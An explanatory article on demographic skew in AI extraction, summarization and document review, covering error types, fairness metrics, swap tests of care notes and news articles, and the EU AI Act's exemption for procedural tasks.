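# Demographic skew in AI extraction, summarization and document review

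## Extraction, summarization and document review, and how their errors can fall unevenly

In AI systems that process documents, demographic skew is a systematic difference in errors, omissions or wording between groups of people on the same task. These systems do four main jobs. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of a page into machine-readable text. Extraction pulls facts such as names, dates or diagnoses out of a text. Summarization produces a shorter version of a text. Document review sorts a collection of files by relevance, sensitivity or urgency. The term comes from litigation, where lawyers go through both sides' papers to find those relevant to the case.

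People often regard extraction, summarization and document review as neutral because the system only handles what is already on the page. Hospitals and local councils now use AI for these tasks on records about individual people. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports on interviews by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, with 39 social workers in 17 councils. Many said that AI transcription tools saved them time, but the researchers found that assessments of the tools prioritized efficiency over outcomes for the people in care.

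### One file, four tasks

In an invented case, a social worker visits Mrs Florence Adeyemi, aged 84, in 2014, types two pages of notes and adds a few lines by hand. The social worker records that Mrs Adeyemi has fallen twice since March and cannot wash without help, and that her daughter, Hope, does the shopping. Years later, the council scans its paper files and wants to know which clients in them need a new assessment.

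The scan is an image, so OCR must first turn it into text. OCR can replace one character with another (substitution), add one (insertion) or drop one (deletion), the three kinds of error that the *Urdu Katib Handwritten Dataset* (2026) paper describes for handwriting. If OCR reads the "m" in Adeyemi as "rn", the client becomes Mrs Adeyerni, and the mistake can carry into every later step, as *A Task-Centric Survey of Long-Document Visual Question Answering* (2026) warns of recognition errors in general.

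Named entity recognition (NER) is the form of extraction that finds the names of people, places and organizations and labels each by type. The system can miss a name altogether, which is likely with a name like Hope that is also an ordinary English word. It can mislabel a name, for example by tagging a person called Florence as a city. It can also get the boundary wrong and return "Florence" without the surname. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition* (Xi, Deng and Wang, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical terms and found that most of its errors were boundary errors. Language models can also produce a name that appears nowhere in the source, which older taggers that only marked words in the text could not do. *Padārtha* (2026), a benchmark for classical Sanskrit, has a separate error category for these invented names.

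The harm from a missed name depends on the task. In redaction, which means finding and removing identifying details before sharing a file, the name stays visible to outside readers. If the task is to find everything the council holds on Mrs Adeyemi, the search doesn't return her file.

Summarization has its own kinds of error. An omission leaves out something that matters, such as the two falls. A hallucination adds something the source does not support, such as a diagnosis of diabetes. A change of wording keeps the fact but alters its force, as when "cannot wash without help" becomes "would benefit from some support with personal care". Deciding what counts as an omission takes judgement, because a summary has to leave out most of its source. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of machine-written hospital discharge instructions, restricts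 the term to missing information that was clinically important and necessary for safe care.

Finally, the council sorts the files into those that need a new assessment and those that need no action. Mrs Adeyemi's file can be wrongly sorted as needing no action, and the file of someone who needs nothing can be sent for assessment, which takes up a social worker's afternoon.

### Which errors are common, and which are easy to miss

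*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) collected comments from ten physicians, in their own words, on 147 summaries of patient charts. The physicians reported missing information 46 times, but hallucinated or erroneous information only five times. One of those five was a serious error in which the summary called a patient's narrowed heart valve moderate, although a note recorded it as severe. The tool ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) of input and output together, far fewer than current models can. Another 27 comments concerned technical limits of this sort.

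Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found a different mix of errors in a newer count, *One note in three*. In the summer of 2026, they ran 142 medical consultations through three commercial note-writing tools. They used AI models to propose errors, then had other model calls try to refute each one. Of the 618 findings that were not refuted, 33.5% were wrong output, 29.3% were additions and 23.1% were omissions. One note described a patient who gave his name as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman". None of the tools had a patient record to use, and a hospital system that fills in name and sex beforehand would prevent some errors of this kind.

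The same study gives reason for caution about error rates in general. On a sample of the proposed errors, the reviewing model upheld 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one, with nothing else changed. An error rate therefore means little without the counting standard behind it, and two studies with different standards can disagree about the balance of omissions and inventions even if neither has made a mistake.

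Omissions are also harder to catch than other errors, because they leave no text to point at. For a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each pair differing by one planted error, and asked AI judges to score both versions. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where chance would give 50%. If a summarizer drops more facts about one group than another, an automated check of this type will probably miss most of the difference.

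Model summaries seem to change wording often, though the measurement is crude. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that summaries shifted the sentiment of their source in 21.86% of cases on average. This figure compares each summary only with its own source, so it doesn't measure differences between groups, but it does show that wording changes enough for such differences to be possible.

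### Recall, precision and character error rate

Recall is the share of relevant items that a system finds. If a file contains 20 names and the system finds 18, recall is 18 ÷ 20 = 0.90.

Precision is the share of the items a system reports that are correct. If the same system reports 24 names and 18 of them are right, precision is 18 ÷ 24 = 0.75.

Precision and recall need to be read together, because a system that flagged every word as a name would have perfect recall but be useless. For redaction, recall usually matters more, since one surviving name can identify someone, while an extra blacked-out word is a small loss to the reader.

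Character error rate is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct a transcript, divided by the length of the correct text. Turning "Adeyerni" back into "Adeyemi" takes one substitution and one deletion, and the correct name has seven letters, so the rate is 2 ÷ 7 = 0.29. The rate can exceed 1 when the output is much longer than the correct text. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (2026) therefore reports both the ordinary mean and a mean that caps each page's rate at 1, so that a few pages with very high rates don't dominate the result.

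The measure treats every character alike. On a page of 3,000 characters, the same two mistakes give an error rate below 0.001, which looks excellent even though the client's name is wrong.

### How a group enters the data

Any of these systems can perform differently for different groups even when the file has no field for ethnicity or sex, because other details in the file carry that information, most obviously the person's name.

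Language models split text into tokens before processing it, and a familiar name may be one token while a rarer one is split into several. For example, "Emily" can be a single token, while "Emilee" becomes "Emi" and "lee". *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compared first names across the tokenizers of 12 language models, using Florida voter records to associate names with groups. Among 7,469 of the more common names, 47.2% of White-associated names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of Black-associated names. The figures were 49.8% for male-associated names and 25.7% for female-associated names. Name frequency and length account for part of this, but after adjusting for both, the odds of being a single token were still only 0.42 times as high for Black-associated names as for White-associated ones.

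That is a difference in the input, not an error rate. The researchers also found differences inside three small models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B) between single-token and split names from the same group, but they do not claim to have isolated tokenization as the cause. How often each name appeared in the training data, which they could not observe, may matter as much.

Pronouns and titles reveal sex in most English case notes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models made covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) raises the possibility that machine summaries give unequal space to speakers of different languages in the European Parliament. Script can also matter in OCR, because the system has to recognize the script itself.

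Errors can also depend on a document's provenance, which includes its country, institution, period, author and physical form. If one group's records come mostly from a clinic that kept faded carbon copies, OCR will make more mistakes on that group's files even if nothing in the text suggests who the people are.

Models can often infer ethnicity from a résumé even after the name is deleted. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models résumés without names but with languages, hobbies and volunteering that fitted a Singaporean ethnic group and gender. The models identified ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Spoken languages were the strongest cue. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell to 0.130 once the researchers removed the languages along with all the other cues.

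But Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so their design could not show how much the other cues revealed on their own. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave every résumé the same language line and varied only the prose about community work and interests. Nine open-weight models, including Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Phi-4, still picked the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with the faintest cues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% depending on the model. The effect varies across settings. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), which used German résumés generated by language models, reports that gender remained strongly recoverable after anonymization, but ethnicity only weakly.

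### An average that hides a gap

Suppose a system searches files that contain 10,000 names, of which 9,000 belong to people in a larger group and 1,000 to people in a smaller one.

| Group | Names | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 9,000 | 8,910 | 90 | 0.99 |
| Smaller | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 0.80 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,710 | 290 | 0.971 |

Overall recall is 0.971, but the smaller group has a tenth of the names and 200 of the 290 misses. The tool misses one name in five in that group and one in a hundred in the larger group, so the miss rate is twenty times higher for the smaller group. A buyer who sees only the overall recall may well be satisfied.

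Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, describe a system that is right on all 90 cases from one group and wrong on all 10 from another, yet still scores 90%. They propose reporting results separately for each group, which they call disaggregated evaluation. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) extends this concern about overall scores to the public leaderboards that use them to rank language models.

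Separate figures for each group can also mislead. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) points out that data usually differ between groups, so even a model that does as well as possible for every group will not generally perform equally well across them. In the invented example, the 1,000 names might all come from handwritten pages. The misses would still affect those people, but better handwriting recognition would help them more than changing how the system treats names. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers use a swap test, which changes only a name, pronoun or group label in a document and compares the outputs.

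### Different, wrong, or consequential

Evidence about differences between groups can help show whether the outputs differ, whether the difference is an error, and whether it changes what happens to anyone. These are separate questions, but people often cite findings on one as if they settled the others.

Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, note that English grammar alone will make summaries about women differ somewhat from summaries about men, and that such a difference need not be harmful. Deciding whether a difference is an error requires checking the source. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, did this with case notes from a London council, each in a male and a female version. Google's Gemma, a 2024 model, summarized one man's hospital stay as treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, and the same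 stay for a woman as a fall and "subsequent health complications". Rickman searched the original notes for the diagnoses and found that almost none were invented, so the likelier error was omission from the women's summaries. This is inclusion bias, where a person's group affects how likely a fact is to be included in a summary. Rickman also found wording bias, where the same fact is described in different language. One man had a "complex medical history", while his female counterpart had a "medical history". Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on the same notes.

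A single omission cannot establish either kind of bias. One physician in the study by Kahl and colleagues noticed that a summary had left out a woman's premenstrual disorder, although her doctors had changed her medication for it, and wondered whether the model gave less weight to women's symptoms. It is impossible to tell from one chart whether the omission had anything to do with her sex, because there is no equivalent chart for a man to compare it with.

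Consequences are harder still to measure, because they depend on what people do with the output. If a council can reassess only 50 of 1,000 clients, the average difference in scores between groups may be a poor guide to who ranks in the top 50. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) tested ten language models on two allocation tasks and found that common bias measures did not reliably capture disparities in the resulting allocations. The résumé experiments also differ on consequences. Tan and colleagues found that their models favoured markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, whereas Chen and Xiao, whose models could also recover people's backgrounds, put any common effect on suitability scores below 0.13 points out of 100.

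Neither experiment included a recruiter. Barocas and colleagues warn that a laboratory test leaves out the person who acts on the system's output, who may correct an error or make it worse. Rickman expects a social worker's face-to-face assessment to soften the first impression given by a skewed summary, but doubts it would remove that impression entirely. This is a reasonable guess, but the study did not test it.

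## The argument that these tasks are neutral

The view that document processing is neutral is about the tasks more than the models. People who hold it can accept that a language model has learned prejudices from its training text and still think that those prejudices have little opportunity to affect the output when the model is copying names out of a file.

### The view at its strongest

A system that lists the dates in a letter can only return dates, and anyone with the letter can check them, whereas a system that recommends whom to hire can favour an applicant for reasons that appear nowhere in the application. Steen and Markert concede a version of this argument for summaries, because the source limits which people and facts a model can use. This might reduce how much new bias the model can introduce, as long as it is faithful to the source.

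Many of these tasks also have a correct answer. Mrs Adeyemi's surname has seven letters in a fixed order, and a system that returns different ones has made a mistake whatever her background. On this view, skew is one kind of inaccuracy, and a more accurate system would fix it. Arithmetic partly supports this. If a system misses a share m of all names, and a group has a share s of the names, the group's miss rate cannot exceed m ÷ s, the rate when every miss falls on that group. If m is 0.1% and s is 10%, the limit is 1%. As overall accuracy approaches 100%, the largest possible gap between groups approaches zero.

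The output then goes to a person, who makes the decision. A social worker with a summary of Mrs Adeyemi's file decides whether she gets help with washing, usually after a visit, and can open the file if the summary looks thin.

Defenders also argue that a faithful tool should not correct its source. If nine men and one woman attended a board meeting, a summary that gives them equal space misleads its readers about who ran the meeting. If the board should have more women, defenders say, the company is responsible for appointing them. Similarly, a tool used to review documents for a lawsuit would misinform the court if it ranked papers higher because their authors were from under-represented groups.

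Some evidence fits this view. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) varied the age, gender and background of people in short requests. They found significant bias when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o decided whether to approve the requests, but little when the models summarized them.

### The exemption in EU law

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that covers many tools for hiring, public benefits, asylum and the courts. Article 6(3) exempts a provider from those duties if its system meets one of four conditions, on the reasoning that such a system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Two of the conditions fit document processing. They cover systems that perform "a narrow procedural task" and systems that perform "a preparatory task" before someone makes an assessment. The other two cover systems that improve work a person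 has already finished and systems that detect departures from past patterns of decisions.

Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples of narrow procedural tasks: turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates. Its examples of preparatory tasks include indexing, searching, processing and linking data.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, but predicting or judging something about them is.

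The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these rules to particular tools:

| Tool | Status in the draft | What would end the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Scans visa files, converts them to text and files them in fixed folders | Could be exempt | Ranking or hiding documents, or labelling them "useful" or "less useful" |
| Organizes information from CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | Scoring applicants' suitability |
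| Transcribes or translates asylum interviews, or writes "neutral summaries" of them | Exempt | Adding things the applicant did not state, judging credibility or linking statements to the law |
| Extracts relevant facts from court claims and groups similar claims | Could be exempt | Also suggesting text for the judge's decision |

Anonymizing court documents needs no exemption, because the Commission treats it as ancillary administration that falls outside the high-risk category altogether.

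The exemption depends on a tool's role in a decision, and no one has to show that the tool is equally accurate for everyone. Once a system meets one of the conditions, the European Commission requires no separate assessment of harm and accepts that some risks may remain. Providers assess their own systems and must describe the intended purpose, why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition applies and why the system does no profiling. They do not have to include error rates, either overall or by group. The Commission acknowledges that mistakes in an automatic court transcript may affect fundamental rights, but still places a plain transcription tool outside the high-risk category. The exemption is therefore not evidence that summaries or transcripts are free of skew.

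The Commission also gives less weight to human review than defenders of neutrality do. A provider cannot make a system exempt just by requiring a person to check its output. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work.

The draft is weakest on summaries. A tool that summarizes asylum files loses its exemption if it adds something the applicant did not state, but the Commission does not mention leaving something out. Yet tools that only organize asylum files must not omit any items. The Commission also warns that a court transcription tool might become high-risk if another system then summarizes the transcript or selects the key arguments. It is hard to see why selection should matter more in a courtroom than in an asylum file, where the examiner may read the summary first.

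If Mrs Adeyemi's council were in the EU, scanning and filing its old records would probably be exempt. Sorting clients by whether they need a new assessment involves judging their health, which looks like profiling. If one product did all these jobs and its combined output materially influenced decisions about clients, every part would lose the exemption, because the Commission assesses such a system as a whole.

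This reading could change. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026 and appears not to have adopted a final version by early December.

The duties will also take effect later than planned. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July, and EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists it as in force. The high-risk rules for areas such as hiring, benefits and asylum will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. Providers that use the exemption must still document their reasoning and register the system, though with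 less paperwork.

The Omnibus also acknowledges in its preamble that bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk category. It therefore extends to their providers and users a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A company selling an exempt summarizer may thus be able to use ethnicity data to test it for bias, but the high-risk rules do not require the company to do so.

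### Replies to the argument

Huijzer and Chen point out that one text has several valid summaries, and that choosing between them draws on what the summarizer already knows. A one-sentence summary of Mrs Adeyemi's notes could report her falls, her need for help with washing or the shopping her daughter does for her. A nurse working on fall prevention would want to know about the falls, while an official checking how much unpaid help she receives would want to know about the shopping. An instruction to "summarize this file" doesn't specify which to report, so the model has to apply some standard of importance, which it may have learned from text that treats groups differently.

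But a model could apply a standard evenly, for example by ranking falls above shopping for every client. Huijzer and Chen call summaries subjective by nature, yet their experiment found little difference between groups. This reply establishes only that skew is possible even when every sentence of a summary is true. In Rickman's study, for example, the women's summaries left out diagnoses that the men's included.

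Extraction involves selection too, though someone usually makes the choice before the system runs. If a form has one box for a first name and one for a surname, the correct entries for Florence Adeyemi are clear. But the form doesn't fit a person who uses a single name, as many Indonesians do, and the system has to choose how to enter a Spanish client's two surnames. It can fill in the form exactly as instructed and still produce worse records for some groups.

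High overall accuracy does not ensure accuracy for small groups. A system that misses one name in a thousand overall could miss every name from a group that makes up 0.1% of the names, without anyone intending it.

Human review is least likely to catch omissions, because they give the social worker no reason to open the file. The council could tell its staff to reread every file, but then the summaries would save no time.

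The remaining claim is that a faithful tool should reproduce the imbalances in its source. Better accuracy figures can't settle it, because it depends on what fairness requires.

### Equal representation or faithfulness

Suppose the minutes of a residents' meeting name eight men and four women, each of whom raised one complaint of similar importance. A summary has room for six names.

Under a standard of equal representation, groups should appear equally often in the output. If a source names eight men and four women, a summary that names six of them should include three men and three women. Steen and Markert reject this standard for summarization because the model would have to counteract its source, which conflicts with representing it faithfully. They require instead that a summarizer not amplify any bias in the source. A summary that names four men and two women would meet this requirement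 because it includes half of each group.

They apply the idea of inclusion bias to people, whose apparent group should not affect whether a summary mentions them. To measure the bias, they calculate each group's odds of inclusion (the chance of being included divided by the chance of being left out), divide the larger odds by the smaller, and subtract one. A score of zero means no bias. The table shows what the scores would be if a tool treated many such minutes the same way.

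| Summary | Men named | Women named | Men's odds | Women's odds | Inclusion bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 3 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 0.6 | 3 | 4 |
| Same share of each group | 4 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The summary that passes one standard fails the other, so a claim that a summarizer is "unbiased" means little until someone names the standard.

Steen and Markert use a different reference point for hallucination bias, which occurs when the people a model invents come disproportionately from one group. Because invented people don't appear in the source text, the measure compares their distribution with an even split. If nine in ten of the residents a tool invented were men, the score would be 0.4, where 0 is an even split and 0.5 means all of them came from one group.

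Representation bias, Steen and Markert's broadest category, covers any difference between summaries of similar content about different groups, including differences in quality or emphasis. To test for it with the residents' minutes, a researcher would write one set of versions with only male speakers and another with only female speakers. The researcher would then mask names and pronouns in the summaries and check whether each summary resembles those from its own set more than those from the other. If 70% do, the score is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, and 50% would give zero. They treat a high score only as a warning sign.

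This broad measure is more useful for a care file than counting names. A summary of Mrs Adeyemi's file will always mention her, but it could leave out a fall, and counting names wouldn't detect the omission.

Steen and Markert also showed that the choice of standard can mislead badly. They ran four deliberately simple summarizers on CNN and Daily Mail news articles, in which 62% of gendered words were male. Random picked any three sentences, and Lead picked the first three. Topic picked six sentences from sports stories but only one from family stories. Sexist picked the sentences with the most male words in sports stories and the most female words in family stories.

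| Summarizer | Bias score against an equal split | Bias score against the source's own split |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Lead | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Topic | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Sexist | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Sexist looks like the fairest of the four summarizers when measured against an equal split of men and women, because it added women to the family stories and the sports stories had few women to remove. Comparing the summaries with the source corrects most of this, but Topic still scores worse than Sexist, even though it ignores gender. Men appear more often in sports stories, so favoring sport looks like favoring men. Steen and Markert attribute this to the source, not the summarizer. A reader might reply that women lose space whether the source or the summarizer is the cause.

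The definitions are not presented as universal. They rest on the assumption that people want a summarizer to reflect its source, including any biases. A critic of the neutrality view may dispute that assumption.

### Counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a standard for individuals. A system is fair to a person if its output would have had the same probabilities had that person belonged to another group. They write this as:

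P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A is the person's group, X is everything else on record about them, Ŷ is the system's output, and U is background circumstances that the group does not affect. Both sides of the equation start from the same real person, with record x and group a. The left side is the chance of output y given the person's actual group. The right side is the chance of y if the group, and everything that depends on it, were changed to match a′. The two must be equal for every possible output and every alternative group.

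Suppose one of the women at the residents' meeting complained about a broken lift. A swap test changes her name to a man's, leaves the rest of the minutes alone and checks whether the summary still includes the complaint. Counterfactual fairness also takes into account how the minutes would have differed if she had been a man. If the minute-taker wrote up men's complaints in full and women's in half a line, a man with her complaint would have had a longer entry, and the summary might have included it. A summarizer that follows the minutes exactly therefore passes the swap test but can fail the counterfactual standard.

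A faithful tool can therefore pass on unfairness from whoever wrote the source. The wider standard is harder to apply because someone has to work out what the minutes would have contained if she had been a man, which requires a model of how the minute-taker behaves. A swap test needs only a second copy of the document with the demographic details changed, but it doesn't detect unfairness already in the source.

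### When the group is relevant

Identical output is sometimes wrong. For example, a haemoglobin level of 125 grams per litre is below the World Health Organization's general threshold for anaemia in men, which is 130, but above the threshold of 120 for women who are not pregnant. A good summary may need to mention anaemia for the man and should not mention it for the woman. A swap test would record a difference here, even though the same line for both patients would be wrong for one of them. Swapping can also produce records that make no sense, such as a man's record with a cervical screening result.

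Domestic violence is a harder case, because sex affects how likely abuse is but doesn't show whether a particular client is being abused. Suppose a note records that a client's partner answered every question and would not leave the room. Women are more often the victims of sustained abuse by a partner, so a model might keep this sentence in a woman's summary and drop it from a man's. A man who is being controlled at home would then lose the one detail that might have alerted a reader, even if the omission could be defended as a sensible use of background rates. The sentence takes little space, so the safer rule is to keep it for both. The response may rightly differ, since a women's refuge is a suitable referral only for the woman.

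Silvia Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019) offers a way to express the distinction. A person's group can affect an output along several causal routes, and only the unfair ones must have no effect. The haemoglobin threshold would be a fair route, while a habit of treating women's pain as less important would be unfair. Doctors or social workers still have to decide which routes are fair, ideally before anyone sees the results, because almost any difference can be explained as relevant afterwards.

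### Observations for and against neutrality

If the neutrality view is right, the outputs for the two versions in a swap test should differ no more than the outputs from two runs on the same version, apart from differences that specialists have approved in advance. The test also needs enough pairs to detect rare differences. If 100 pairs show no difference, the true rate of differences could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. With 1,000 pairs, the limit is about 0.3%.

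The best evidence that OCR and name extraction are neutral would be equal accuracy across groups on ordinary files. If accuracy were equal only on pages of matching quality, that would support the narrower claim that the system handles the names themselves evenly. If a gap between groups remained as overall accuracy improved, that would be evidence against the view that better systems are enough to close it.

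The strongest evidence against neutrality in summarization would be that a model repeatedly keeps a fact for one group and omits it for another, when specialists had marked that fact as essential before seeing any output.

Testing the claim that a person still decides requires a separate experiment, in which some professionals read the summaries and others read the full files. Human review would be working as its defenders expect if both sets of readers made the same decisions about each demographic group, but not if those who read only the summaries refused help to one group more often than those who read the full files.

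## Summaries of the same document with the person's group changed

Researchers have changed the person's group in care notes, news articles, written requests and résumés, then compared the summaries. Most of these tests showed little difference on average, but in the test on care notes, one model wrote less directly about women's health than about men's.

### How a swap test works

Researchers first choose documents in which changing the person's group makes sense. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models prioritize emergency patients, excluded from its comparison 22 cases in which the patient's group could not sensibly be changed.

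They then write a second version of each document. In Mrs Adeyemi's notes, "Mrs Florence Adeyemi" would become "Mr Frank Adeyemi" and "she" would become "he", while the two falls, the help with washing and Hope's shopping would stay the same. To test ethnicity instead, they could keep "Florence" and change the surname to "Atkins".

Changing the name and the gender together leaves it unclear which one the model responds to, so *EQUITRIAGE* also changed them separately. In one version, "Keisha, 59-year-old female" became "Keisha, 59-year-old male". In another, Keisha became Aaliyah, which is also a Black female name. If the second change alters the output as much as the first, the model is probably sensitive to names in general and not to gender.

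The system then summarizes both versions with the same instruction and settings, preferably several times, because most language models give slightly different output on each run. Before comparing the summaries, researchers usually mask names, pronouns and titles, since "he" and "she" would otherwise count as a difference. They can count words, score the tone, check which people or facts appear, or see whether the two summaries lead to different decisions.

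The last step is to compare the difference between groups with the difference that any small change to the text would make. An earlier test of pain treatment had found that GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, disadvantaged Asian men in particular. *Compared to What?* (2026) reran the test and found that, for nearly every comparison in which changing the demographic group had a statistically significant effect (one unlikely to arise by chance), paraphrasing the text or putting an extra sentence in front of it also had a significant effect, so the original result may have had little to do with race.

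### Care notes from a London council

Rickman took social workers' descriptions of people's needs from the records of 3,046 older people, written between 2010 and 2020. Rickman removed duplicates, passages shorter than 200 words or longer than 500, and passages that would not make sense with the person's gender swapped. That left 617 passages, 361 about women and 256 about men, each paired with a gender-swapped version.

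Four models summarized both versions of each note: Google's Gemma (the 7-billion-parameter version) and Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion), both from 2024, and Google's T5 and Meta's BART, both from 2019. Each model used six length settings, from a 50-token limit to no limit. The 617 notes therefore produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. Local Government Lawyer, a British news site, incorrectly reported 29,616 pairs.

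Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between men and women in any word or theme, while Gemma's showed many. The table gives some of Gemma's word counts, with 3,702 summaries in each column.

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| able | 689 | 848 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
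| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The gap for "text" is so large because Gemma often opened a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", where the man's would begin "Mr Smith has care needs". In a summary limited to 50 tokens, that opening also takes space that could have held a diagnosis.

Rickman also drew up lists of terms for four themes and counted how often they appeared.

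| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used 4.7% more physical health terms and 8.1% more mental health terms for men than for women. Both differences are statistically significant, but neither is large. The individual pairs of summaries that Rickman quotes differ more strikingly. In one pair, the man "was referred for reassessment after a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck", while the woman's summary mentions only her "current situation and her healthcare needs". Rickman chose these pairs as examples, so they show how serious an omission can be but not how often such serious omissions occur.

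Rickman checked 29,616 summaries for invented diagnoses, using a list of 54 medical terms, and found 18 cases across all four models, 11 in women's summaries and seven in men's. That is too few to explain a gap of 674 physical health terms. It is more likely that the models left diagnoses out or replaced them with vague phrases like "health complications".

Press coverage concentrated on the finding that Gemma downplays women's needs. The evidence for this is good, but the word counts are more mixed. Gemma used both "able" and "unable" more often for men, so it did not simply portray men as more disabled. It stated more directly what men could and could not do, and wrote more often of women's "ability" and "needs". The more direct wording is not always more useful. In one of Rickman's pairs, the man is "a disabled individual" and the woman is "a wheelchair user", which is more informative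 for a social worker. Rickman also writes that Gemma used more subjective language for men, but the table's totals for men and women are almost identical.

Some of the words are also rare. "Complex" appears in at most 4.5% of the men's summaries and 2.8% of the women's.

Llama 3 also prepared the documents it summarized. It rewrote every note to correct spelling and punctuation, then produced the version with the other gender. Rickman discarded any pair whose sentence counts or words per sentence didn't match, apart from gendered words, and reports that the theme terms were equally common in both versions. The differences in Gemma's summaries are therefore unlikely to come from other changes Llama 3 made during the swap. But because Llama 3 was summarizing prose it had already tidied, its summaries might have differed less by gender than they would on notes as social workers typed them. Repeating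 the test with notes prepared by a different model would show whether this happened.

Rickman ran each version only once per length limit, so there is no direct measure of how much Gemma's summaries vary by chance. Chance seems an unlikely explanation, though, because the pattern was regular and recurred in a repeat of the analysis on about 400 synthetic care notes. Gemma again mentioned health more for men, and Llama 3 again showed no significant difference.

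### News articles with the names changed

Steen and Markert ran their swap test on older models: two versions each of BART and Pegasus, trained specifically to summarize news, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model. They used 683 English news articles in which human annotators had already marked every mention of each person, so they did not have to rely on software that might be biased to work out whom each pronoun referred to. They made 20 versions of each article by changing first names, pronouns and titles, for a total of 13,660.

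The experiment used two sets of articles. In the first, half the people in each article were men and half were women, so the two groups competed for space in the summary. In the second, everyone in an article had the same gender.

Gender barely affected who appeared in the summaries. The seven models had inclusion bias scores between 0.00 and 0.04, so one gender's odds of inclusion were at most 4% higher than the other's. Low scores could also mean that the measure misses bias, so Steen and Markert told the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to focus on the women in the text. Its score rose from 0.04 to 0.71, which shows that the measure can detect a strong preference.

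When the models invented people, between 81% and 94% of those whose gender Steen and Markert could identify were men, which corresponds to hallucination scores of 0.31 to 0.44.

Part of the male skew comes from the altered documents. Many of the articles date from around 1990, and the models sometimes restored the well-known name that the researchers had changed, or added a first name the article didn't give. Llama 2's most frequent inventions included Mikhail Gorbachev and Richard Nixon. The skew in these cases comes from who was in the news at the time. Changing surnames as well as first names made little difference to the scores. More worryingly, BART and Pegasus credited articles to journalists who had not written them, mostly men, such as the CNN contributor David Frum. This error doesn't depend on a swapped name, so it could just as easily happen with an unaltered article.

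Summaries from one version of BART also presented women in senior jobs as exceptional. They contained "first woman" 12 times and "first female" 11 times, but "first man" only once and "first male" never. One summary called Melissa Levin her company's first female executive, which the article did not say. These 23 phrases are too few among thousands of summaries to affect an average, but anyone reading a summary that contains one would see it.

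To test for racial bias, Steen and Markert also changed surnames, using names that Americans associate with Black or White people. Each set had 12,240 documents. Six of the seven models again scored between 0.01 and 0.04 for inclusion. The same version of BART scored 0.17, favouring people with Black-associated names. Steen and Markert did not measure hallucination by race, because they would have needed a tool to guess the race of people the models had invented.

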